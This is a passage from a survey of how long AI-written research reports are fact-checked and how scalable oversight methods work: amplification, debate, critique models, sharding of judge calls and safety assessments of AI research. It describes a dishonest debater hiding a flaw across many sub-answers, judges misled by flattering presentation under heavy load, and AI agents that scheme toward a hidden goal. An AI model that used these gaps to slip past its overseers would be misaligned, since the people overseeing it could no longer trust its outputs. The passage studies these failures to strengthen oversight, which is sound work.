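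The opposite mistake is a plausible claim with the wrong source. Another report in DeepFact says 75% of US participants in the 2024 PILLAR trial preferred an injection to daily pills for preventing HIV. The press release it cites doesn't mention that trial, which was still running. Other studies have found similar preferences, so a verifier that searched widely and ignored the attribution might have accepted the sentence.

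### How DeepFact chose and labelled its claims

DeepFact labels whole sentences, copied word for word, as "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory". Huang and colleagues kept the sentences whole to avoid errors from splitting them.

Experts couldn't check every sentence, so the researchers sampled 40 from each report by importance and risk. Importance runs from 5, for a claim whose removal would break the report's argument, down to 1, for irrelevant text. In one example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3 and 5% from level 2. Within each level, the chance of picking claim j is

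wⱼ ÷ (sum of the weights at that level)

where w is 1 if an automatic verifier accepted the claim and a larger number, ρ, if it didn't. Suppose a level has ten claims, the verifier rejected two, and ρ is 3. Each rejected claim has a 3 in 14 chance of being the first pick, compared with 1 in 14 for each of the others. This finds more serious errors than plain random sampling does, but the sample no longer shows how common errors are in the report. Of the test sentences that the researchers hadn't deliberately falsified, 27% were unsupported, which probably overstates the rate for whole reports.

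The experts were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with a first-author paper on the subject. They wrote the research questions and chose the reports they felt most confident checking. The reports contained 143 hidden test sentences with known answers. The researchers had introduced an error into 120 of these and verified the other 23. For example, they swapped the papers credited with two findings in one sentence and changed "among the factors" to "the primary factor" in another.

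Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly. Someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%. Even if the experts wrongly rejected all 23 correct sentences, they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. The test seems sound, because the experts agreed with 99.3% of the answers when they later saw how the researchers had made them.

Huang and colleagues blame the length of the reports, the scattered evidence and the experts' blind spots, which high confidence concealed. In a pilot study, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but less well after that. Small differences in expertise mattered too. A specialist in training language models with reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval, and vice versa. A second annotator doesn't necessarily help, because annotators outside their exact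 specialty tended to defer to the first. Their agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

### Disputing a label with evidence

Since the experts' labels were unreliable, Huang and colleagues let verifiers challenge them, in a procedure they call *Audit-then-Score*:

1. A verifier judges every claim and gives its reasons.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its verdict and evidence.
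3. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons for the current label, and changes the label only if the new case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the verifier against the revised labels.

The experts acted as auditors for three rounds, facing a stronger verifier each time. They didn't know how good the verifiers were, and the researchers told them that both sides made mistakes. Their accuracy on the hidden sentences rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

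In the first audit, the verifier alone was right about 73% of the time, so the experts did better with it than either did alone. After seeing the verifier's case, the experts corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden sentences, and it misled them on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, the experts and the verifier were both wrong, and the procedure can't fix such shared errors because it depends on disagreement.

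The experiment had no group that took a second look without a verifier, so extra time may explain some of the gain. The audits did at least take less expert time than the original labelling. The whole project took over 400 expert-hours, and on the test set the first round used 65.5% of the experts' time.

### A document-level agent against claim-by-claim checkers

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' document-level verifier, writes several search queries for each sentence. It summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries omit. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more before giving its verdict. A grouped version checks five or ten related sentences together so they share searches.

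Older checkers follow the usual claim-by-claim pipeline and use short search results as evidence. The table compares both kinds of checker on 621 sentences, with every checker using GPT-4.1. GPT-Researcher is a general search agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | negligible |
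| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of five | 77.9% | 88.2% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of ten | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |

About 60% of the sentences are supported, so a verifier that approved everything would do about as well as the best claim-by-claim checker. Those checkers mostly fail by rejecting supported sentences, because they reject any claim that a short search result doesn't confirm, and one rejected claim fails the whole sentence. GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake, accepting sentences that merely resemble its sources.

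DeepFact-Eval also reads more of the report and more of each source, so these results don't show that sentences are better units than claims. An atomic-claim checker with the same evidence might do much better.

Checking a 200-sentence report would cost about $232 one sentence at a time and $42 in groups of ten. Grouping raises the error rate from 16.6% to 23.7%, though Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minor. With GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1, checking one sentence at a time reached 87.2% accuracy.

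The benchmark may favour DeepFact-Eval, because versions of it were the challengers in the last two audits and labels changed in response to their arguments. On older datasets, it matched 85% of the labels in SciFact and 82% in Factcheck-Bench, but only 55% in ExpertQA. When experts reviewed 30 of the ExpertQA disagreements without seeing either verdict, they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

### Scoring the whole report

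Rubrics cover qualities that no single claim has, such as depth and organization. Fan and colleagues had a model score whole reports from 0 to 4 on five such qualities. Perplexity's reports scored highest for coherence, at 3.60, although the source fully supported the claim in only 56% of their claim–source pairs. A reader could easily take the smooth writing as a sign of careful research.

A judge that reads the whole report can also miss structural faults. Fan and colleagues found that such judges often overlook repetition, so they used pairs of paragraphs as the unit and scored up to 30 pairs per report.

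The score can depend heavily on the judge. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) graded investment reports on comprehensiveness, coherence, analytical depth and the quality of their assumptions. Grading one report by hand took tens of hours, so they tested three models as substitutes on reports about eight companies. With the same written guidance, GPT-5's comparisons of two reports matched the experts' 80% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 54% and Claude Sonnet 4's 31%.

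*CompareDR* scores reports individually and also compares them directly. Its 360 reports come from nine systems answering the same 40 questions. Of its 1,099 criteria, 776 are used to judge a single report on points such as whether a spending estimate states its assumptions. The other 323 are used to judge which of two reports does something better. For example, one report on Japan's elderly consumers might model several scenarios for total demand, while another analyses separate groups of buyers. Both can meet every requirement, so deciding which is more useful requires comparing them.

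The judge, GPT-5.5, compares each pair in both orders to reduce any preference for the report it reads first. The combined method agreed with a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs. The same model agreed on 67 when asked which full report was better, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The combined method also missed all seven ties. All 80 human preferences came from one member of the project team, so they are a weak standard for judging either method.

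Comparison helped more when the researchers edited reports to make them better, worse or equally good. The combined method classified 65% of the edits correctly, compared with 41% when the judge scored every criterion separately. The combined method recognised 80% of the improvements but only 48% of the deteriorations. The edits mostly did not change the facts, and the researchers chose each method's cut-off on the same reports, so the results give little evidence of how well either method would find false claims.

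Agreement with the reviewer was lowest on evidence, at 59%. *CompareDR* can look up important claims during scoring, and this exposed some errors. One report on removing alcohol from wine described the operating temperatures of one machine but cited a study of a different process. The check lowered that report's evidence score from 4 to 3. Across the 80 pairs, however, agreement was 69 with or without the results of these checks. Preferences between whole reports can evidently be predicted quite well without checking whether the evidence supports the claims, so these preferences are a poor test of factual accuracy.

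### Faults that lie above the claim

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* shows what specialists notice when they read answers about their own papers. Its 20 error patterns fall into seven categories, and several of them can occur when every claim is true:

- **Missed main point.** An answer about a method's limitations discussed its computing cost but left out the exponential growth that was the paper's central concern.
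- **Question redirection.** A scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and got an account of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, "but it's not the question that was asked."
- **Disjointed synthesis.** Asked how a line of research had developed, the system described each paper separately and never connected them.

Ten scientists first commented freely on answers and then used a checklist based on the schema. Without the checklist, eight noticed a missed main point and eight noticed a disjointed answer, but only one noticed invented citation details. With the checklist, eight found such details. The scientists needed little help finding faults in the answer as a whole but much more finding small ones, where the checklist made them look at details they had taken for granted.

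The answers came from Mixtral, a small model from 2023, so the counts are weak evidence about current systems. The categories still apply to newer ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* found in an initial review that search agents strayed off topic more often than they invented things outright. A claim-by-claim check would score an accurate digression as fully correct.

### Human reviewers with small and large units

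Researchers have also tested which unit makes human reviewers more consistent. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging the faithfulness of 120 summaries, with three reviewers for each summary. Reviewers either rated the whole summary or gave a yes-or-no verdict on each clause, which the researchers averaged. On a 100-point scale, judging by clause reduced the standard deviation between reviewers from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. Some of this reduction comes from averaging many verdicts, which tends to smooth out individual differences. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

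A later experiment, *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), shows that the best unit depends on what is being judged. Six physicians evaluated 300 answers that doctors, GPT-4 and Llama had written to patients' questions. They judged either the whole answer or up to six of its sentences, with the full answer in view. The table shows their agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The sentence column gives results for two ways of scoring the verdicts.

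| Question | Whole answer | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A physician can check one sentence against medical knowledge, but the sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. The physicians agreed poorly on risks with either unit, probably because they had to think of warnings that were missing.

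Judging whole answers may also have led the physicians to underrate short ones. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and their correctness score was 0.78 when the physicians rated whole answers but 0.99 when they rated sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that reviewers mistook length and elaboration for accuracy. If so, reviewers would overrate a long report even more when judging it as a whole.

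Both experiments measured agreement, and reviewers can agree on a wrong verdict. DeepFact's specialists also judged single sentences, and without help they got about two fifths of the hidden ones wrong. Both experiments used material that was easier to check than a research report, since *LongEval*'s reviewers had a source document to compare with and the clinical answers averaged under 200 tokens.

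Smaller units took more time. The physicians spent about 460 seconds on an answer when judging it sentence by sentence and 239 when judging it whole. Judging only three sentences took about as long as judging the whole answer, and the ratings correlated above 0.8 with those from six sentences. Krishna and colleagues similarly found that judging half the clauses nearly preserved the ranking of the summaries. Such samples are good enough for comparing systems, but not for approving a particular report.

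## Dividing the work of oversight

A person who must approve a particular report but doesn't have time to read it all closely can give part of the checking to AI systems. The person then judges only a few pieces, so the design must specify who chooses them and why a verdict on one piece should count for the whole report. The table compares three scalable oversight designs on these points.

| Design | What the human judges | Who chooses it | What must hold |
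|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | An answer built from answers to smaller questions | The human, or a fixed program | The smaller answers are right and contain everything the larger question needs |
| Debate | One disputed point | Two opposing AI debaters | The honest debater can find a false point, and the human can recognise it |
| Critique | One alleged flaw | An AI assistant | The assistant reports the flaws that matter |

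### Building an answer from smaller answers

*Iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trains a model on questions that are too big for the person teaching it. Each round has four steps:

1. The person asks a smaller question that would help, and a copy of the current model answers it.
2. The person asks several more, with the earlier answers in view.
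3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give the combined answer directly.

The model can then handle slightly harder questions, so the person can use it to answer even harder ones. In one example, the person has to choose between two public transit system designs. The smaller questions are which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person still decides how to weigh cost against usefulness, but never has to judge a whole design at once.

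Here the person chooses the units but doesn't check every small answer. Those answers come from a model trained in earlier rounds, so a mistake in one can carry into the larger answers built from it. The method also assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues think this is realistic, partly because the improvement in each round can be small.

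Their experiments used five computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a program split the questions, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks this way.

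*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applies a related design to whole books. A fixed program cuts the book into chunks, and a model summarises each chunk, then groups of those summaries, and so on until there is a single summary of the book. Human labelers compare each summary only with the text it summarises, which at the higher levels consists of other summaries, so they can judge a summary of a book they haven't read. Without this division, each training example would cost more than 50 times as much.

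Local verdicts can establish that the final summary is good only if every summary below it keeps what the levels above will need. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's "hand". The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only a short passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Small signs of growing love or resentment are a harder case because each may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary. Every labeler can then rightly approve their own summary even though the book's main theme has been lost.

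People who had read the books gave the final summaries much lower ratings than labelers gave the individual pieces, because errors built up from level to level. Only about 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. The models were versions of GPT-3 that could read about 2,000 tokens at a time. A current model can read a whole novel, but a human judge who reads only the summaries still can't tell what was left out.

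Splitting up an argument has also caused problems. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also calculate when several small checks should work better than one large one. In their example, five randomised checks of a matrix multiplication meet the targets for both false acceptances and false alarms, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort doesn't. However, they assumed how hard each check would be for a person and didn't test the checks on people.

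### Letting opponents find the disputed point

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) leave the choice of unit to two AI systems with opposing interests. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human picks one winner based on which gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a human on where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the human's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters have now narrowed the question to how long a passport takes, so the human doesn't have to compare beaches, prices and weather. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses the debate, because she has conceded that Bali is a better choice than Alaska.

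Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a large claim by deciding a small one. Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, so Bob picks that half. Alice splits it and counts again in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and test whether that number is prime.

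For a 100-page summary, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters reveal only the parts they want to dispute. This could be much more efficient than checking a random sample of claims, which can easily miss a rare error, because a debater who knows where a false claim is can point the judge directly to it.

The method assumes, in the words of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested it only in a small game, where the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The dishonest debater had to commit to one wrong digit in advance; without that rule, accuracy was 74.4%.

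Human judges have beliefs of their own. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people were given difficult questions and told the AI system was usually but not always right. Some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This gave no overall advantage, but it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Neither study tested a full debate, but both suggest that showing people the relevant evidence isn't always enough.

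Debate also works better when a conclusion follows from a chain of deductions, because one faulty step defeats the conclusion. An argument built on many weak pieces of evidence can survive the loss of one. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. They acknowledge that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

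### A flaw that neither debater can find

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where, which is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes it in debates where debater A splits a problem into parts and answers each one, and debater B picks an answer to dispute. A can choose the parts so that only one answer is wrong and neither debater can work out which.

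The paper's example is testing whether a number is prime. Suppose A claims that a huge number is prime, divides its possible factors into 100 ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The number is actually the product of two large primes, and the smaller one is in one of the ranges. B can quickly show that the number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't find a factor. But finding the range that contains the factor could take longer than is feasible on any computer. As far as B can tell, each range has a 1% chance of being the one A is wrong about. If B guesses, the judge will probably see a range with no factor in it and side with A.

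In this case B could run the test in front of the judge, but most arguments can't be settled that way. A research report might base its conclusion on 100 estimates, one of which is badly wrong. If no one can tell which one, checking them one at a time won't help much.

Later debate protocols reduce the computation that the honest debater needs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original theory let the honest debater simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps, which is impossible in practice for large problems. In their protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

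*Prover-estimator debate* deals with the hidden flaw more directly. B gives a probability that each answer is right, and no longer has to find the wrong one. In the example, B can give every range a 99% chance of containing no factor and still deny that the number is prime. A then has to dispute one of these probabilities, which is hard if A can't locate the factor either. According to the proof outline in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, if A obfuscates again in the next round, B's probability will be off by at most 1/q², which is one in 10,000 with 100 parts.

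The protocol therefore helps with arguments whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the probabilities. Arguments that fail if any one probability is slightly wrong remain a problem. The results are mathematical, so they don't show whether human judges would handle the probabilities well.

### An assistant that points to a flaw

An AI assistant can also choose the unit without an opponent. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of short summaries. One summary describes a story set in a medieval kingdom but, according to the critique, should mention that the setting is a video game. The reader can confirm this from the story, which names Minecraft. Because the error is an omission, checking the summary's claims might not have revealed it.

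People found about 50% more flaws when they had critiques from a model. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead them. The method relies on checking a critique being easier than finding a flaw.

A valid critique shows that an output has a flaw, but the lack of a critique is only weak evidence that the output is sound, because the assistant may have missed a flaw or failed to mention it. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models told good answers from bad with how well they explained what was wrong. They found no clear sign that the second ability was catching up with the first as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques. A model's overall score for an output can therefore be worth keeping even when the model can't name a flaw to justify it.

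### How many verdicts to request at once

Once the units are chosen, a verifier still has to judge them all. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) studies how the decision load, here the number of verdicts per call, affects AI judges. Sharding divides the criteria among several calls, each with all the evidence, so the load changes while the unit and the text the judge reads stay the same.

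Several calls also use more computation than one, so the researchers included a single call with a larger budget. If there are K criteria and S calls with a budget of B each, the comparison is:

| | Total budget | Budget per verdict | Verdicts per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharding | S × B | S × B ÷ K | K ÷ S |
| One call, full budget | S × B | S × B ÷ K | K |

The main test used PaperBench, a set of attempts to replicate AI research, for which experts had marked each criterion as met or not met. On one submission with 116 criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 judged one criterion per call, and its agreement with the experts was 0.789, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When one call had to return all 116 verdicts, agreement was 0.604. Giving that call the full budget didn't improve agreement (0.598).

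The budgets in this test were less equal than the table suggests. The full-budget call could write at most 8,000 tokens, while the 116 small calls could write up to 1,500 each, or 174,000 in all. Each small call also read the submission separately. The result is good evidence that dividing the criteria helped, but the extra computation may also have helped.

Judging criteria in groups can work better than judging one per call. In another test on the same submission, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, agreement was 0.860 for groups of 32, 0.734 for single criteria and 0.697 for all criteria in one call. The groups of 32 also used fewer input tokens than single criteria, about 51,000 compared with almost 1.2 million.

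Akinwande and colleagues also tried to make the single call more rigorous by requiring a supporting quotation before every verdict. The table shows how Sonnet's agreement with the experts changed as the number of criteria grew.

| Criteria | One call | One call, with quotations | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.772 | 0.691 | 0.650 |
| 32 | 0.729 | 0.672 | 0.807 |
| 64 | 0.586 | 0.689 | 0.753 |
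| 116 | 0.553 | 0.661 | 0.737 |

With 16 criteria, the plain single call did best. With 32 or more, groups of four did best, and quotations made up only part of the difference at the highest counts.

Dividing the criteria can also make up for a weaker judge. On the 116 criteria, Sonnet with sharding reached 0.75, while the stronger Opus 4.6 reached 0.68 in one call and 0.75 with the full budget. The gains were smaller on legal documents that lawyers had graded, where Opus 4.8 scored 0.655 with groups of four, 0.612 with one call and 0.628 with the full budget.

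In several other tests, sharding brought little or no benefit:

- **Clinical trials.** Judges answered 22 questions about possible bias in each trial. Asking one question per call raised the agreement of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, from 0.340 to 0.416. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 gained nothing reliable.
- **Biographies.** Agreement didn't fall when judges checked 30 atomic facts in one call instead of ten. Each fact was easy to look up in the Wikipedia article they had.
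- **Code.** A verifier could judge 64 separate patches in one call without becoming less accurate.
- **Arithmetic.** When Haiku checked multiplications, a larger budget with instructions to work step by step gave perfect agreement at every load. With only eight multiplications, one ordinary call was also perfect, and sharding lowered agreement to 0.52.

To explain this pattern, Akinwande and colleagues write the chance that a judge flags a criterion that the work fails to meet as

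chance of flagging = ρ × g(b ÷ n) × h(n)

where b is the budget for the call, n is the decision load, and ρ is the chance that the evidence can expose the failure at all. The factor g rises with the budget per verdict, and h falls once the load exceeds what the judge can handle. A larger budget raises only g, while sharding also raises h. On the arithmetic problems, a formula of this kind explained 91% of the variation in Haiku's agreement. For harder work, a developer would have to find the right group size by testing the judge on labelled examples.

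By contrast, splitting the criteria themselves into smaller checks made no difference or reduced agreement on average, although it helped with one dataset and a mid-sized judge. A checklist can therefore be too long for one call even if each item is already small enough. Akinwande and colleagues also found that overloaded judges are easier to mislead with a flattering presentation of the same work, and that sharding reduces this weakness but does not remove it.

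All the judges in the main comparisons were Claude models. People may have a similar limit, since the annotators in the DeepFact pilot concentrated less well after the first several claims. But people also need time to reread the evidence for each new group of claims.

### When one check decides the matter

A small unit doesn't help much if the verifier has no reliable way to judge it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked when weaker models can review code patches by stronger coding agents. Hidden official tests showed that 101 of GPT-5.4's 154 attempts to fix reported software problems were defective. Of those 101, 76 left out something necessary.

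One patch was supposed to make a program accept only True and False. It added a check that looked right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the program still accepted 1. A reviewer could read that line by itself several times without noticing the fault, but running the program with 1 as the input exposes it at once.

The researchers gave six reviewer models two kinds of evidence about the same patches. One was a set of organised notes on the changes, the requirements and possible omissions, none of them independently checked. The other included the results of the official tests. The table covers 122 patches, 90 of them defective.

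| Reviewer | Notes: defects caught | Notes: correct patches rejected | Test results: defects caught | Test results: correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

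When the reviewers had only the notes, those that caught more defects also rejected more correct patches. Five of the six caught more defects and rejected fewer correct patches when they had the test results, and the smallest model did far better with them than GPT-4.1 had with the notes alone.

Guo and colleagues stress that this is an upper limit. The official tests also determined which patches counted as correct, so a reviewer who saw the test results mostly had to read them properly. Still, the comparison shows that the quality of the evidence mattered more than the reviewer's size or how the notes were organised.

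A working system has to produce its own tests. Guo and colleagues built a system that rejects empty patches, looks for new errors in the code and writes a test from the problem description. It keeps the test only if the original program fails it, since otherwise passing the test wouldn't show that the patch fixed anything. Llama-3.1 8B, a weak reviewer, decides the remaining cases. On 121 of the patches, the system caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the correct patches. Most of the wrong rejections came from Llama, which decided 85 cases without a conclusive check.

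The generated tests weren't decisive either. Rejecting a patch that failed a test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time. About 74% of all the patches were defective, so rejecting every patch would have been right nearly as often as rejecting only those that failed a test.

### Parts that still need judgement

No official test can show that an advanced AI system is safe to deploy. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is safe. People and agents then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden goal.

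Some parts of such an assessment remain hard to judge no matter how finely reviewers divide it. For example, researchers may train a small model to behave badly and study how to detect the bad behavior. A reviewer can check the code and the arithmetic, but must also decide how much the experiment reveals about a much more capable model. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake can invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say that how often this is true in alignment research is an open question.

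Combining the parts is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how AI agents behave. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability falls to about 0.1%. If the shared assumption makes the ten papers no stronger as evidence than one, the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 33%. Each paper may report its own results accurately, so checking the papers separately won't reveal that the combined estimate is overconfident.

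Papers can share errors because the agents that wrote them have the same weights and training data, their human reviewers have the same biases, or the research uses the same methods. Dividing the work among copies of one model therefore lowers the decision load but doesn't provide independent opinions. Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal the problem, because the papers in a group can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated.

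According to Bowkis and colleagues, a safety assessment has to combine uncertain estimates that may all be wrong for the same reason, and existing oversight methods don't handle this well. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which probabilities affect which others, could help account for the dependencies that researchers know about.

Another option is to base the assessment on fewer papers, which simplifies the dependencies but requires the overseers to trust whoever selected the papers. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent instead write a few new papers that capture what the larger collection found. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. Its success would show how much information the new papers had kept, but not whether the original conclusions were right.
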